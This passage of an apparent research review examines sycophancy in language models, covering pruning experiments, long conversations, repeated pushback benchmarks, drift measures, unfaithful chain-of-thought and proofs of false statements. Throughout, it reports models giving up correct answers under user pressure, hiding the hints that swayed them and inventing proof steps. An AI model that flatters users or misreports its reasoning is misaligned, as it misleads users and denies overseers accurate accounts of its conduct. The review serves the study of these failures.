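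An overlap of about a third is strong evidence of some shared machinery, since there were billions of weights to choose from, though part of the machinery may be specific to users. It is unclear what the shared weights do. Both sets of prompts contained a statement for or against an answer and the fact-recall questions did not, so some of the shared weights might only help the model copy or avoid an option that the prompt mentions, regardless of whether the statement is credible.

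Pruning did not consistently reduce flattery or social sycophancy. Llama's feedback on users' work was about as positive as before, and Qwen's became slightly more positive. Both models' scores on ELEPHANT's tests barely changed. So even if factual sycophancy is a form of in-context updating, flattery may need a different explanation.

### The trade-off with useful updating

If the same process produces sycophancy and useful corrections, a model that resists users may also resist good evidence. In the comparison described earlier, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

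Because half of the suggestions were correct, these rates imply that Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions from credible sources. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false suggestions from credible sources and at least 56% of the false ones from users.

A model would have been right on exactly half of these questions whether it always changed its answer or never did, so a low rate of agreement with users is not in itself better. Sonnet 5 was much more sycophantic than Opus 5, but it also distinguished more between users and credible sources, with a difference of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus 5. Neither model could have known that the credible sources in this test were right only half the time, no more often than the users.

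Opus 5 might have been harder to sway simply because it changes its answers less readily in general. To rule out such differences between models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also compared each model with itself under measures against sycophancy, such as an instruction to check the user's claims before agreeing. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to follow credible sources. The reduction in sycophancy correlated closely with the reduction in following credible sources (0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones). On a test that measures only sycophancy, this would look like an improvement even where the model had become more stubborn.

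### Why both accounts can be true

The approval account explains how training produced sycophancy, while the updating account describes how it operates when the model answers. Pretraining teaches a model to use its context, because earlier text often helps predict what comes next. Training on approval could then increase the weight the model gives to what users say. The resulting model would be sycophantic because people had rewarded agreement, but it would agree through the same process that lets it learn from a textbook.

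This would explain why models follow suggested answers early in pretraining but only later start to back down after a bare objection. It also fits the partial overlap in weights, and the finding that users have more influence than a friend but less than an expert. More extreme versions of either account are harder to reconcile with the evidence. The models preferred a professor's answer to the user's too often for sycophancy to be only a bid for approval, and they gave the user's opinion more weight than a friend's, which they should not have done if they were only weighing evidence.

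Researchers could measure how much approval-seeking contributes to sycophancy by comparing the influence of users and neutral third parties on a model before and after preference training. If the training mainly teaches models to accommodate users, the gap between the two influences should grow. If it mainly makes models more or less responsive to context in general, both influences should rise or fall together.

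### Where volume and sycophancy meet and part

Flooding can sway a model even when there is no user to please. The repeated answers in Hu and Qu's experiment had no stated speaker, and the pressure in GroupQA came from web documents. Sycophancy does not require volume, because a single short sentence from a user can cause it, and an expression of doubt may be enough.

Adding unrelated text can reduce the influence of information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed 32,000 tokens of unrelated mathematics, science and programming before a user's message. On its own, this text lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 percentage points. When it came between the user's profile and the message, the profile's effect fell from 7.0 points to 3.9. A single relevant paragraph close to the question therefore had more influence than 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text. These results are consistent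 with other text taking a share of the model's attention.

Both problems can occur when a user keeps repeating a claim or pastes in many documents that support it. The updating account predicts that the model will treat the additional text as further evidence, even if it comes from the same source. The approval account predicts that the model will respond to signs that the user is getting impatient. Either could make the model give in, so if it does so after a user insists five times, we can't tell which one was responsible. It would help to compare this with a conversation in which the same five statements come from documents and the user has no opinion.

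The evidence for a shared mechanism comes mostly from tests of single claims. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested agreement between several sources, they described the agreement in one sentence instead of supplying each source's report. Their pruning experiment therefore does not show whether the weights that support sycophancy also make a model count ten paraphrases as ten pieces of evidence. If they do, pruning them should weaken the effects of both repeated documents and a user's opinion.

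## Long conversations and long reading

A long conversation can change a model's answer because the user keeps objecting, because the model learns about the user, or because of the length alone. These factors usually increase together, so if a model agrees more after fifty messages, the cause is unclear. Experiments that vary them separately suggest that adding unrelated text has the least consistent effect.

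### Length and information about the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical text with equally long conversations that revealed something about a fictional user. The technical text slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, but the personal conversations raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points. The increase appeared even when the conversation came from a different user than the one asking the question, so the models were not just adapting to what they knew about the person. Perhaps a personal conversation makes an agreeable reply seem more fitting, whoever is asking.

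*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Prasad with about 80,000 trials on six models. The length of the earlier conversation reliably affected sycophancy only in models that use fewer than roughly 20 to 24 billion weights at a time. Whether the assistant in that conversation had tended to agree with the user or correct them mattered much more. This resembles in-context learning, with the earlier replies serving as examples of how to respond.

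Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students each took their everyday questions to a GPT 4.1 Mini chatbot in one continuous conversation. The average student sent 90 queries and accumulated about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then had five models answer ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that they did. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong. Before each request, the models received one of the following:

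- nothing;
- a student's real conversation;
- a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model had extracted from that conversation;
- synthetic conversations of the same length about facts and writing tasks, with no information about the student.

The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Synthetic conversations | Real conversation | Memory profile |
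|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no increase reported | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | not significant |

In three models, a summary of the conversation had a much larger effect than the conversation itself, so the amount of text can't explain the increase. However, the prompt with the summary also told the model to personalise its reply, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

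In GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the synthetic conversations had nearly the same effect as the real ones. Much of the effect of a real conversation in these models may therefore have nothing to do with the user. The Llama results are less reliable, because the model produced gibberish after 55% of the synthetic conversations and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers excluded these.

Unrelated text increased agreement here but reduced it slightly in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both teams tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the teams used different unrelated text, and Prasad's results suggest that its content matters. The tests also differed, since one used requests for advice and the other used messages written to invite agreement.

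Jain and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain policies on ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding a student's conversation did not bring the explanations closer to the student's views on average, so length alone did not produce this kind of sycophancy. The match improved only when the model could infer those views from the conversation. For each extra point of accuracy in inferring them, on a five-point scale, the match rose by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini, on a four-point scale.

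### Debate, persuasion and reading

A long context can also change a model's position when there is no user to agree with. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to the context, and then asked the question again. There were four tasks:

- **Debate:** two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds.
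- **Persuasion:** one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's position, using an assigned technique such as presenting facts or evoking empathy.
- **Reading:** a model read and summarised one of 14 political works, such as Marx's *Capital* or Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, cut off at 80,000 words.
- **Research:** a model searched the web for information about one of these works and wrote a report.

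The debate and persuasion tests used moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. The reading and research tests used 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and rent control. Each time, the model had to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. The table shows how often it switched.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
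| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Some of these changes may have been warranted, because the moral dilemmas had no agreed answer and the other model gave arguments. The figures are therefore not error rates. The researchers also chose safety requests that one model had accepted and another had refused. Claude often refused them, which tended to persuade the other model that the request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes may therefore have been towards caution.

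Geng and colleagues tested whether longer conversations had more effect by varying the number of rounds from two to ten for GPT-5 and Claude, using facts or empathy. The models' stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds. Their actions, such as what they would decide as a city official in the same dilemma, kept changing as the conversation went on.

The effect of reading length depended on the text. Four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive works. Reading more of the conservative works generally changed more positions, up to 80,000 tokens, while changes from the progressive works usually appeared early or not at all. The researchers had picked works that produced visible changes, so other books might have less effect. Longer extracts also contain more arguments, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that the models failed to discount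 repetition.

Geng and colleagues then tested whether the sentences most relevant to a question caused the shift. When they hid up to 200 of these sentences in conservative works from Grok 4, it still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases, compared with 90% for the full text. They conclude that the broader framing of the text caused the shift, rather than specific information.

But the reverse test counts against this conclusion. When Grok read only the ten most relevant sentences from a conservative work, it changed its position in 77% of cases. With 50 sentences the figure was 90%, the same as for the full text, so for this model and these works, most of the reading added little. This may be because a political book's outlook is evident in many passages, so a few are enough and no particular one is necessary.

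### Changes from merely asking again

Geng and colleagues report no control for answers that change by chance, such as asking the question again after a neutral task. They tested whether the share of answers that changed after reading was greater than zero, but that share cannot be negative, so ordinary inconsistency could also produce a positive result. A model that picks the same side 90% of the time would, if asked twice, give different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

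The research task used the same survey questions as the reading task, so it provides a rough check on how much of the change after reading was mere inconsistency. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so inconsistency probably explains little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek changed about 10% after research, and inconsistency could account for much of that. Geng and colleagues also found that reading tended to move positions towards the politics of the text, which random changes would not do. The debates used different questions, so they have no similar check.

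The researchers also had the models rate their agreement from 0 to 100. After debate, ratings moved away from the model's original side by an average of 29.2 points for GPT-5, 19.1 for Claude, 18.0 for DeepSeek and 13.4 for GPT-OSS. The share of switched answers can exaggerate a small change, because moving from 49 to 51 counts as a switch between two statements just as moving from 5 to 95 does.

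For GPT-5, whether persuasion with facts was more effective than debate depends on the measure. Persuasion changed a larger share of its answers, by 18 percentage points, but the average movement on the scale was almost the same (29.4 points).

The two measures differ even more for Grok 4 after reading. Averaged over the seven conservative works, it switched 34% of its answers and moved 37 points. Over the seven progressive works, it switched 20% but moved about zero points on average. Inconsistent answers could explain some of this. Opposing effects could also cancel out, because the scale counts movement away from the model's original side as positive and movement further towards that side as negative. This could happen if a progressive book weakened Grok's conservative positions and strengthened its progressive ones.

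The scale has no control for repeated questions either, and inconsistency alone can raise its average above zero. Suppose a model randomly answers 40 or 60 each time. Half of the pairs will show no movement and half will show a 20-point move away from the original side, so the average will be 10 points even though nothing has influenced the model.

### Repeated pushback

Each round of a debate can bring a new argument, but users who push back often just repeat that the model is wrong. The main early tests of such pushback used models that are now outdated.

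*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on their answers to algebra problems and medical questions, supporting a wrong answer if the model had been right and the correct answer if it had been wrong. The models switched between right and wrong answers in 58% of cases, but most of these changes were corrections (44% of all cases, against 15% for new errors). The paper calls all of the changes sycophancy, which makes the models look worse than they were.

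Fanous and colleagues wrote four versions of every challenge, each adding text to the one before. The shortest was only a statement that the answer was wrong. The longest added an appeal to authority, a justification, and a citation with an abstract, made up by another model. The shortest version produced the most corrections. The longest produced the fewest corrections and the most new errors, so the added text made the models' changes less accurate.

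The paper also reports that sycophantic behaviour persisted in 78.5% of the chains of four challenges. This doesn't show that pressure builds up, because a chain counted as persistent if the behaviour changed no more than once, and four coin tosses would meet that condition half the time.

*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) tested small models over up to seven rounds of pushback. When users kept giving negative feedback on its answers, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% after the first round to 30% after the seventh. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 29% after one round to 6% after three and 5% after seven. Random guessing among the ten options would give 10%, so the pushback drove Llama away from correct answers rather than just making its answers random.

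The paper describes this as a weakness that compounds over a conversation, but in one set of results for Claude, initially correct answers changed at a fairly steady rate of about 10% per round. If a model has a 10% chance of giving up a correct answer each round and never returns to it, only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of its correct answers will remain after seven rounds, so accuracy can fall a long way without the model becoming easier to sway. Initially wrong answers changed much more often, in up to half of cases by the fourth round, which suggests the model held them less firmly.

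More recently, Huang and Zhang tested how eleven leading models respond to objections, using about 760,000 replayed conversations. Some replays left out the objection, providing the control that Geng and colleagues lacked. Some objections asserted the opposite answer, while others only questioned the model's answer. A model's rank on one kind barely predicted its rank on the other. On questions with a correct answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working. Each test used only one objection, so the results don't show what happens after many.

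Newer benchmarks examine longer exchanges. *Jagged Judges* (2026) applies the same type of pressure for ten turns, so the effect can be compared with that of a single turn. *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 turns and writes each new challenge in response to the model's last reply. Adapting the challenges is more realistic, but it makes the effect of volume harder to isolate because later challenges may also be better arguments.

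An older benchmark, SYCON-Bench, comes closer to testing repetition alone. In its debate test, the user repeats the same general disagreement word for word in five rounds. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes this design because the user never offers a good reason, so a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. A fuller test would also include conversations in which the user makes valid arguments, and others of the same length in which the user neither objects nor argues.

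### The same rebuttal from a user and side by side

A rebuttal can affect a model differently when it comes from a user than when the model judges it as one of two answers. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and collected pairs of conflicting answers with their reasoning. In one condition, a user replied to the model's answer with the other model's full reasoning. In the other, the model received the question and both answers together and had to choose the more accurate answer.

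| | As a user's rebuttal | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the rival answer, overall | 56% | 44% |
| Adopted it when the original was correct | 45% | 31% |
| Adopted it when the original was wrong | 66% | 56% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a user's rebuttal than when they compared the two answers side by side, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. The side-by-side comparison prevented many mistaken changes but also some corrections. With about half of the original answers correct, the final answers were right roughly 61% of the time after a user's rebuttal and 62% after a side-by-side comparison. The two conditions differed mainly in how readily the models changed their answers, and much less in how well the models told good answers from bad ones.

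The result is consistent with deference to users, but other differences could also have contributed. The user's rebuttal came after the model had already answered, and it was the last thing in the context. Ni's results, described earlier, show that the position of a persuasive paragraph can matter a great deal.

Kim and Khashabi also varied how much of the reasoning the user supplied. The models adopted the rival answer 56% of the time with the full reasoning, 43% with about half of it removed, and 24% with only the answer. More text had more influence, but it also contained more of the argument. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", without the formal request to assess the answer, the rate was 84%. This short, confident sentence was more effective than the full reasoning, possibly because the models took it as an instruction or as a correction from someone who knew the answer.

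### Whether drift levels off

Drift is a gradual change in a model's behaviour over a conversation. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at some level rather than continuing indefinitely. In one experiment, they told models to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone, then asked for changes that conflicted with this, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a product.

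At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's predictions for the next token differed from those of GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation in its context. Their measure, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same kind of distance as in the persuasion score. Over the eight turns of the rewriting task, D went up and down without growing steadily. To estimate where it would settle, they fitted the line

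change in D = a + bD.

If *b* is negative, D tends to fall when it is above a balance point of −a/b and rise when it is below. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the balance point was about 20.4. Reminding the model of its original instructions lowered this to 17.6, but for the 70-billion-parameter Llama the estimate rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a force that pulls the model back towards a stable level. However, the slope would also be negative if D varied randomly from turn to turn. When a die is rolled repeatedly, a six is usually followed by a lower number and a one by a higher one, although nothing pulls the die towards the middle. In a long series of rolls, the slope would be about −1 and the line would explain half of the variation. Without reminders, the larger Llama's slope was −1.05 and the line explained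 49% of the variation. The data are therefore some evidence that drift did not keep growing, but not that anything was correcting it.

The measure also misses any drift that the two models share. If a user persuaded both of them of the same falsehood, they could make the same predictions and D would be zero. D can also be high from the first turn because the two models phrase things differently. The team partly addressed this by having another model rate how well the simulated customers stuck to their goals, and those ratings stayed stable or improved slightly. These experiments tested how well models follow instructions and pursue goals, so they don't show whether a model's factual answers would withstand repeated pressure.

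Other evidence suggests that the effect of a long conversation can level off. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, stated positions changed little after the early rounds, and in theory, repeating one sentence has a limited effect. But accuracy can level off after it has already fallen very low. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Llama's accuracy was down to about 6% by the third round of negative feedback and had barely changed by the seventh.

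## Whether written reasoning resists the push or justifies it

Leading models usually write out a chain of thought before they answer. This reasoning can reveal that a repeated claim has no support, or that a user's suggestion conflicts with the arithmetic. It can also justify an answer that the context has already pushed the model towards. From the text alone, it can be hard to tell which has happened.

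### Producing an answer and defending one

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a geometry problem. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three to get 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, the model may write the same steps but end with 32 cm and never mention the line it copied, in which case the steps do not explain the answer.

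Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. The chain doesn't have to list every internal computation. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong, because a model can rely on a mistake and report it accurately.

To test for faithfulness, experimenters ask the same question with and without something that favours one answer, such as a hint. If the answer changes, they check whether the model mentioned this influence in its reasoning. They can also test whether reasoning changes the answer by asking the question with and without it. With open models, they can use the internal state to estimate which answer the model favours at several points.

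### Hints that models do not mention

Barez and colleagues describe the best-known early test, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts whose example questions all had the correct option in the same position, such as B. The models often chose that position on a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They explained these answers in detail but never mentioned the pattern.

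Both models are long outdated. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested later models trained to reason at length. When the prompt included an answer, the models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model's derivation included the value 0.8 as though the model had calculated it, but an analysis of the internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

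Such rates depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to a Claude Sonnet judge, but 82.6% according to a method based partly on keyword matching. On hints designed to induce sycophancy, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

A hint can also change a model's answer by influencing its reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this argument. One of its examples is the question of whether you could transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, a model wrote that the coin would probably sink or get stuck, and answered no. Suppose a professor's hint that the answer is yes leads the model to think about density instead. It might then write that mercury is denser than the coin, conclude that the coin floats, and answer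 yes for that reason. Although this reasoning would have produced the answer, it would be incomplete by Barez and colleagues' definition, because the model left out the hint, which mattered to the answer.

The source of the influence may matter too, since much of the text that fills a context comes from documents and tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer matched the preference, every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring the answer if the information had come from the tool. However, each scenario had a version for each side of the issue, so a model that ignored the information and took a side would match the preference about half the time.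 The models' answers matched it in only 43% to 58% of cases, so many of the unacknowledged matches may be coincidences.

### Answers with and without reasoning

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes models less sycophantic. It used about 3,000 questions with a correct answer and about 3,000 without one, such as moral dilemmas. In some prompts, the user wrote "I think the answer is" followed by an option. In others, a Stanford professor suggested that the option was possibly true. The suggested option always differed from the model's original answer and was wrong whenever the question had a correct answer. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first.

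The table gives the share of originally correct answers that models gave up for the suggested one.

| Model | User, no reasoning | User, with reasoning | Professor, no reasoning | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
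| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

Reasoning lowered the rate in five of the six models, often by more than half. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the user about twice as often when it reasoned. All six models are now old, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

Feng and colleagues also sorted individual cases by outcome. Across all models and both types of question, their counts add up to about 19,200 cases in which a model followed the suggestion when it answered immediately. With reasoning, the models resisted the suggestion in 44% of these cases. In about 30,100 other cases, the models resisted the suggestion when they answered immediately, but reasoning led them to follow it in 11% of these. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 42% of the switches from resisting to following.

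Llama sometimes chose neither its original answer nor the suggested one. With reasoning, it did so in 31% of cases after a user's suggestion and 37% after a professor's, compared with 4% to 5% without reasoning. Feng and colleagues regard this as independent thinking. But their baseline was the model's answer without reasoning, so some of these changes may have come from the reasoning alone, not the suggestion.

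Other evidence is mixed. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* had eight models make 4,800 judgements about whether statements were true. Reasoning models judged statements true less often than other models did, but more often than people did. In Wan and colleagues' tests, however, Qwen-turbo believed fabricated evidence more strongly when it reasoned. Reasoning may help most when a model can work out the answer itself, as in a maths problem, and less when it has little to reason from except the one-sided text. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

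### What models write when they give in

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasoning that the three open models gave when they followed a suggestion. On questions with a correct answer, the most common problem was inconsistency, where the reasoning supported a different answer or none, but the model still gave the suggested one. Calculation errors and invented facts were less common. On questions without a correct answer, the reasoning was most often one-sided. In one example, a novelist feels guilty about enjoying writing torture scenes that the story needs, and the user thinks the novelist should stop. Qwen2.5 discussed five considerations, presented all of them as reasons for concern, and agreed with the user.

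Feng and colleagues call such reasoning deceptive and say it masks sycophancy, but the classification can't establish this by itself. GPT-4o was instructed to identify the flaw that led to the wrong choice, so it was likely to find one. Any reasoning that reaches a wrong answer to a maths problem must also contain an error, whether or not anyone suggested that answer. A better test would compare these errors with the ones models make when they reach a wrong answer unprompted. The inconsistent cases are stronger evidence, because a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning before it must have come from something else.

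When reasoning did keep a model from following a suggestion, the model rarely rejected the suggestion openly. In most cases, it neither mentioned the suggestion nor gave the suggested option extra attention. The length, vocabulary and sentence structure of the reasoning also barely differed between prompts with and without a suggestion. So when the reasoning doesn't mention a suggestion, readers can't reliably tell whether the model followed it.

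### Reading the answer inside the model

Feng and colleagues also examined the internal states of the open models with Tuned Lens, which translates each layer's state into next-word probabilities. From these they calculated the log-odds of the original answer against the suggested one, a margin like S in the first section. They did this before the reasoning began and at regular intervals during it, by cutting the reasoning short and adding "Therefore, the best answer is".

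When the prompt contained a suggestion, the final layers already leaned towards it before the model had written any reasoning. This initial lean was weaker when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. During the reasoning, the margin between the original answer and the suggestion moved towards the original answer in cases that reasoning corrected, and towards the suggestion in cases that it made worse. In cases where the model adopted the suggestion both with and without reasoning, the lean towards the suggestion grew stronger as the reasoning continued.

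Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed when the model reads the prompt. But part of the pattern behind this conclusion follows from how they sorted the cases. If a group consists of answers that followed the suggestion without reasoning and resisted it with reasoning, its margin will almost inevitably start out favoring the suggestion and end up against it. The remaining group's growing lean toward the suggestion doesn't follow from the sorting, and it suggests that reasoning can reinforce an answer the model has already begun to accept.

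Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found more evidence of an early commitment. They trained a classifier on the internal states of three small open models to predict, before any reasoning, whether a hint would change the answer. Its AUC was 65% to 82%. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case where the hint changes the answer above one where it doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. The initial state therefore helps predict the outcome but does not determine it. The classifier may also have detected how unsure the model was of its own answer, and an unsure model would be easier to sway even without an early decision.

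Mirtaheri and Belkin used another classifier to identify which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen3 8B on one set of questions, with an expert's suggestion as the hint, the classifier's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But a classifier could often identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had not chosen it, so detecting the hint there does not prove that it decided the answer.

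More direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's internal state. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could predict models' final answers from their internal states before the reasoning began. Pushing those states towards a different answer made the models change their answers. Some then supported the new answer with false premises, while others wrote reasoning that did not lead to it. A model can therefore argue for an answer that the experimenters chose.

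A model may also settle on an answer early because it already knows it, rather than because it is biased. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B without trying to mislead them. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the final answer was detectable inside the model long before it appeared in the written reasoning. Stopping early on these questions cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions that took several steps, it cut at most 30%, and much more of the reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer. The models backtracked almost only in responses where their internal leaning also shifted considerably.

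### Reasoning that comes after the answer

Naphade reports that reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than 0.5% in GroupQA, the test with opposing web documents, and concludes that the reasoning mainly rationalised answers the models had already reached.

But the models had already answered when they were told "Now reason step by step about the evidence", so the experiment tested whether models reconsider an answer, not whether reasoning first would have led to a different one. Mirtaheri and Belkin's results suggest that answering before reasoning makes rationalisation more likely. The most effective of their three types of hint inserted an answer as though the model had given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning. Naphade's null result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before answering, as most leading models do.

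Changes in opposite directions could cancel out in this average, as in Naphade's others, but the probabilities before and after reasoning were highly correlated, which makes large hidden changes less likely.

Naphade also tested whether a model can tell which document influenced it most. On 200 questions, Llama 3.1 70B received all the documents and had to name the one whose removal would have the greatest impact. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured how much the probability of "yes" changed. The model named the right document on only 26% of the questions. Guessing would have succeeded roughly 11% of the time, since there were about nine documents per question, so the model had some information about its influences but was usually wrong. The task is especially hard when several documents make the same point, because removing any one of them may change very little, and tiny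 differences can then determine which counts as the most influential.

### Irrelevant text and less checking

A large amount of text can weaken a model's reasoning even when the text doesn't support any answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models mathematics problems from an Olympiad-level test, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. The extract shortened every model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy.

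| Model | Tokens of reasoning, problem alone | Tokens after Shakespeare | Change | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% | 70.8% |

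On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-OSS 120B lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy, while the other models lost less than four. Shorter reasoning is not always harmful. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, occurred when Gemini answered a science question after an unrelated one in the same conversation, and its accuracy fell by only about one point. When Rodionov and colleagues grouped some of the mathematics problems by difficulty, the losses were concentrated among the medium and hard ones.

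Most of the text missing from the reasoning was answer-checking. After the Shakespeare extract, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12% shorter up to the first candidate answer and 36% shorter from there on. If the model mentioned the plays at all, it briefly noted that they were irrelevant and moved on to the problem, so they did not seem to confuse it.

This could mean that the model had simply written something that seemed to need less checking. To rule that out, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost complete, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model rewrite them with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, and in 46% with about 16,000 tokens of it. With the longer text, the word "wait", which often introduces a check, also appeared about half as often. The model gave the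 same reasoning higher confidence ratings when the irrelevant text was present.

Making the models check again helped only partly. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning produced after the Shakespeare extract. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% when the extract stayed in the prompt, and to 71.8% when they removed it. The second figure is close to the 72.7% Gemma achieved without the extract. The irrelevant text therefore made the checks less effective as well as less frequent.

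If one-sided text has the same effect, context flooding would push a model towards an answer and make it less likely to check that answer. Rodionov and colleagues did not test this. Text that argues for an answer might instead prompt more checking, because the model has something to dispute.

### Proofs of false statements

Mathematics is a useful test of whether reasoning resists a false claim, because a false statement has no valid proof. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 501 competition problems so that each required a proof of something false. In one original problem, the task was to find all functions on very large integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). In the altered version, the model had to show that a nonzero function of this kind exists, although none does. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed every alteration.

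GPT-5 did best among the eleven models but still produced a supposed proof in 28.5% of cases. The table shows the results for five of the models. Its last two columns cover only the problems that required a proof, split by whether the model had solved the original, true version.

| Model | All problems | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
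| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.5% | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

Models that solved more of the original problems generally accepted fewer false ones, so current models may do better than the ones tested, which all date from 2025. But lack of ability can't explain all the failures, because GPT-5 "proved" the false version of a problem about a fifth of the time even when it had solved the original.

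The model can reasonably start by assuming that the statement is true, because almost every exercise that says "prove that" has a proof. It goes wrong when it keeps that assumption after the mathematics contradicts it, and invents steps to fill the gap.

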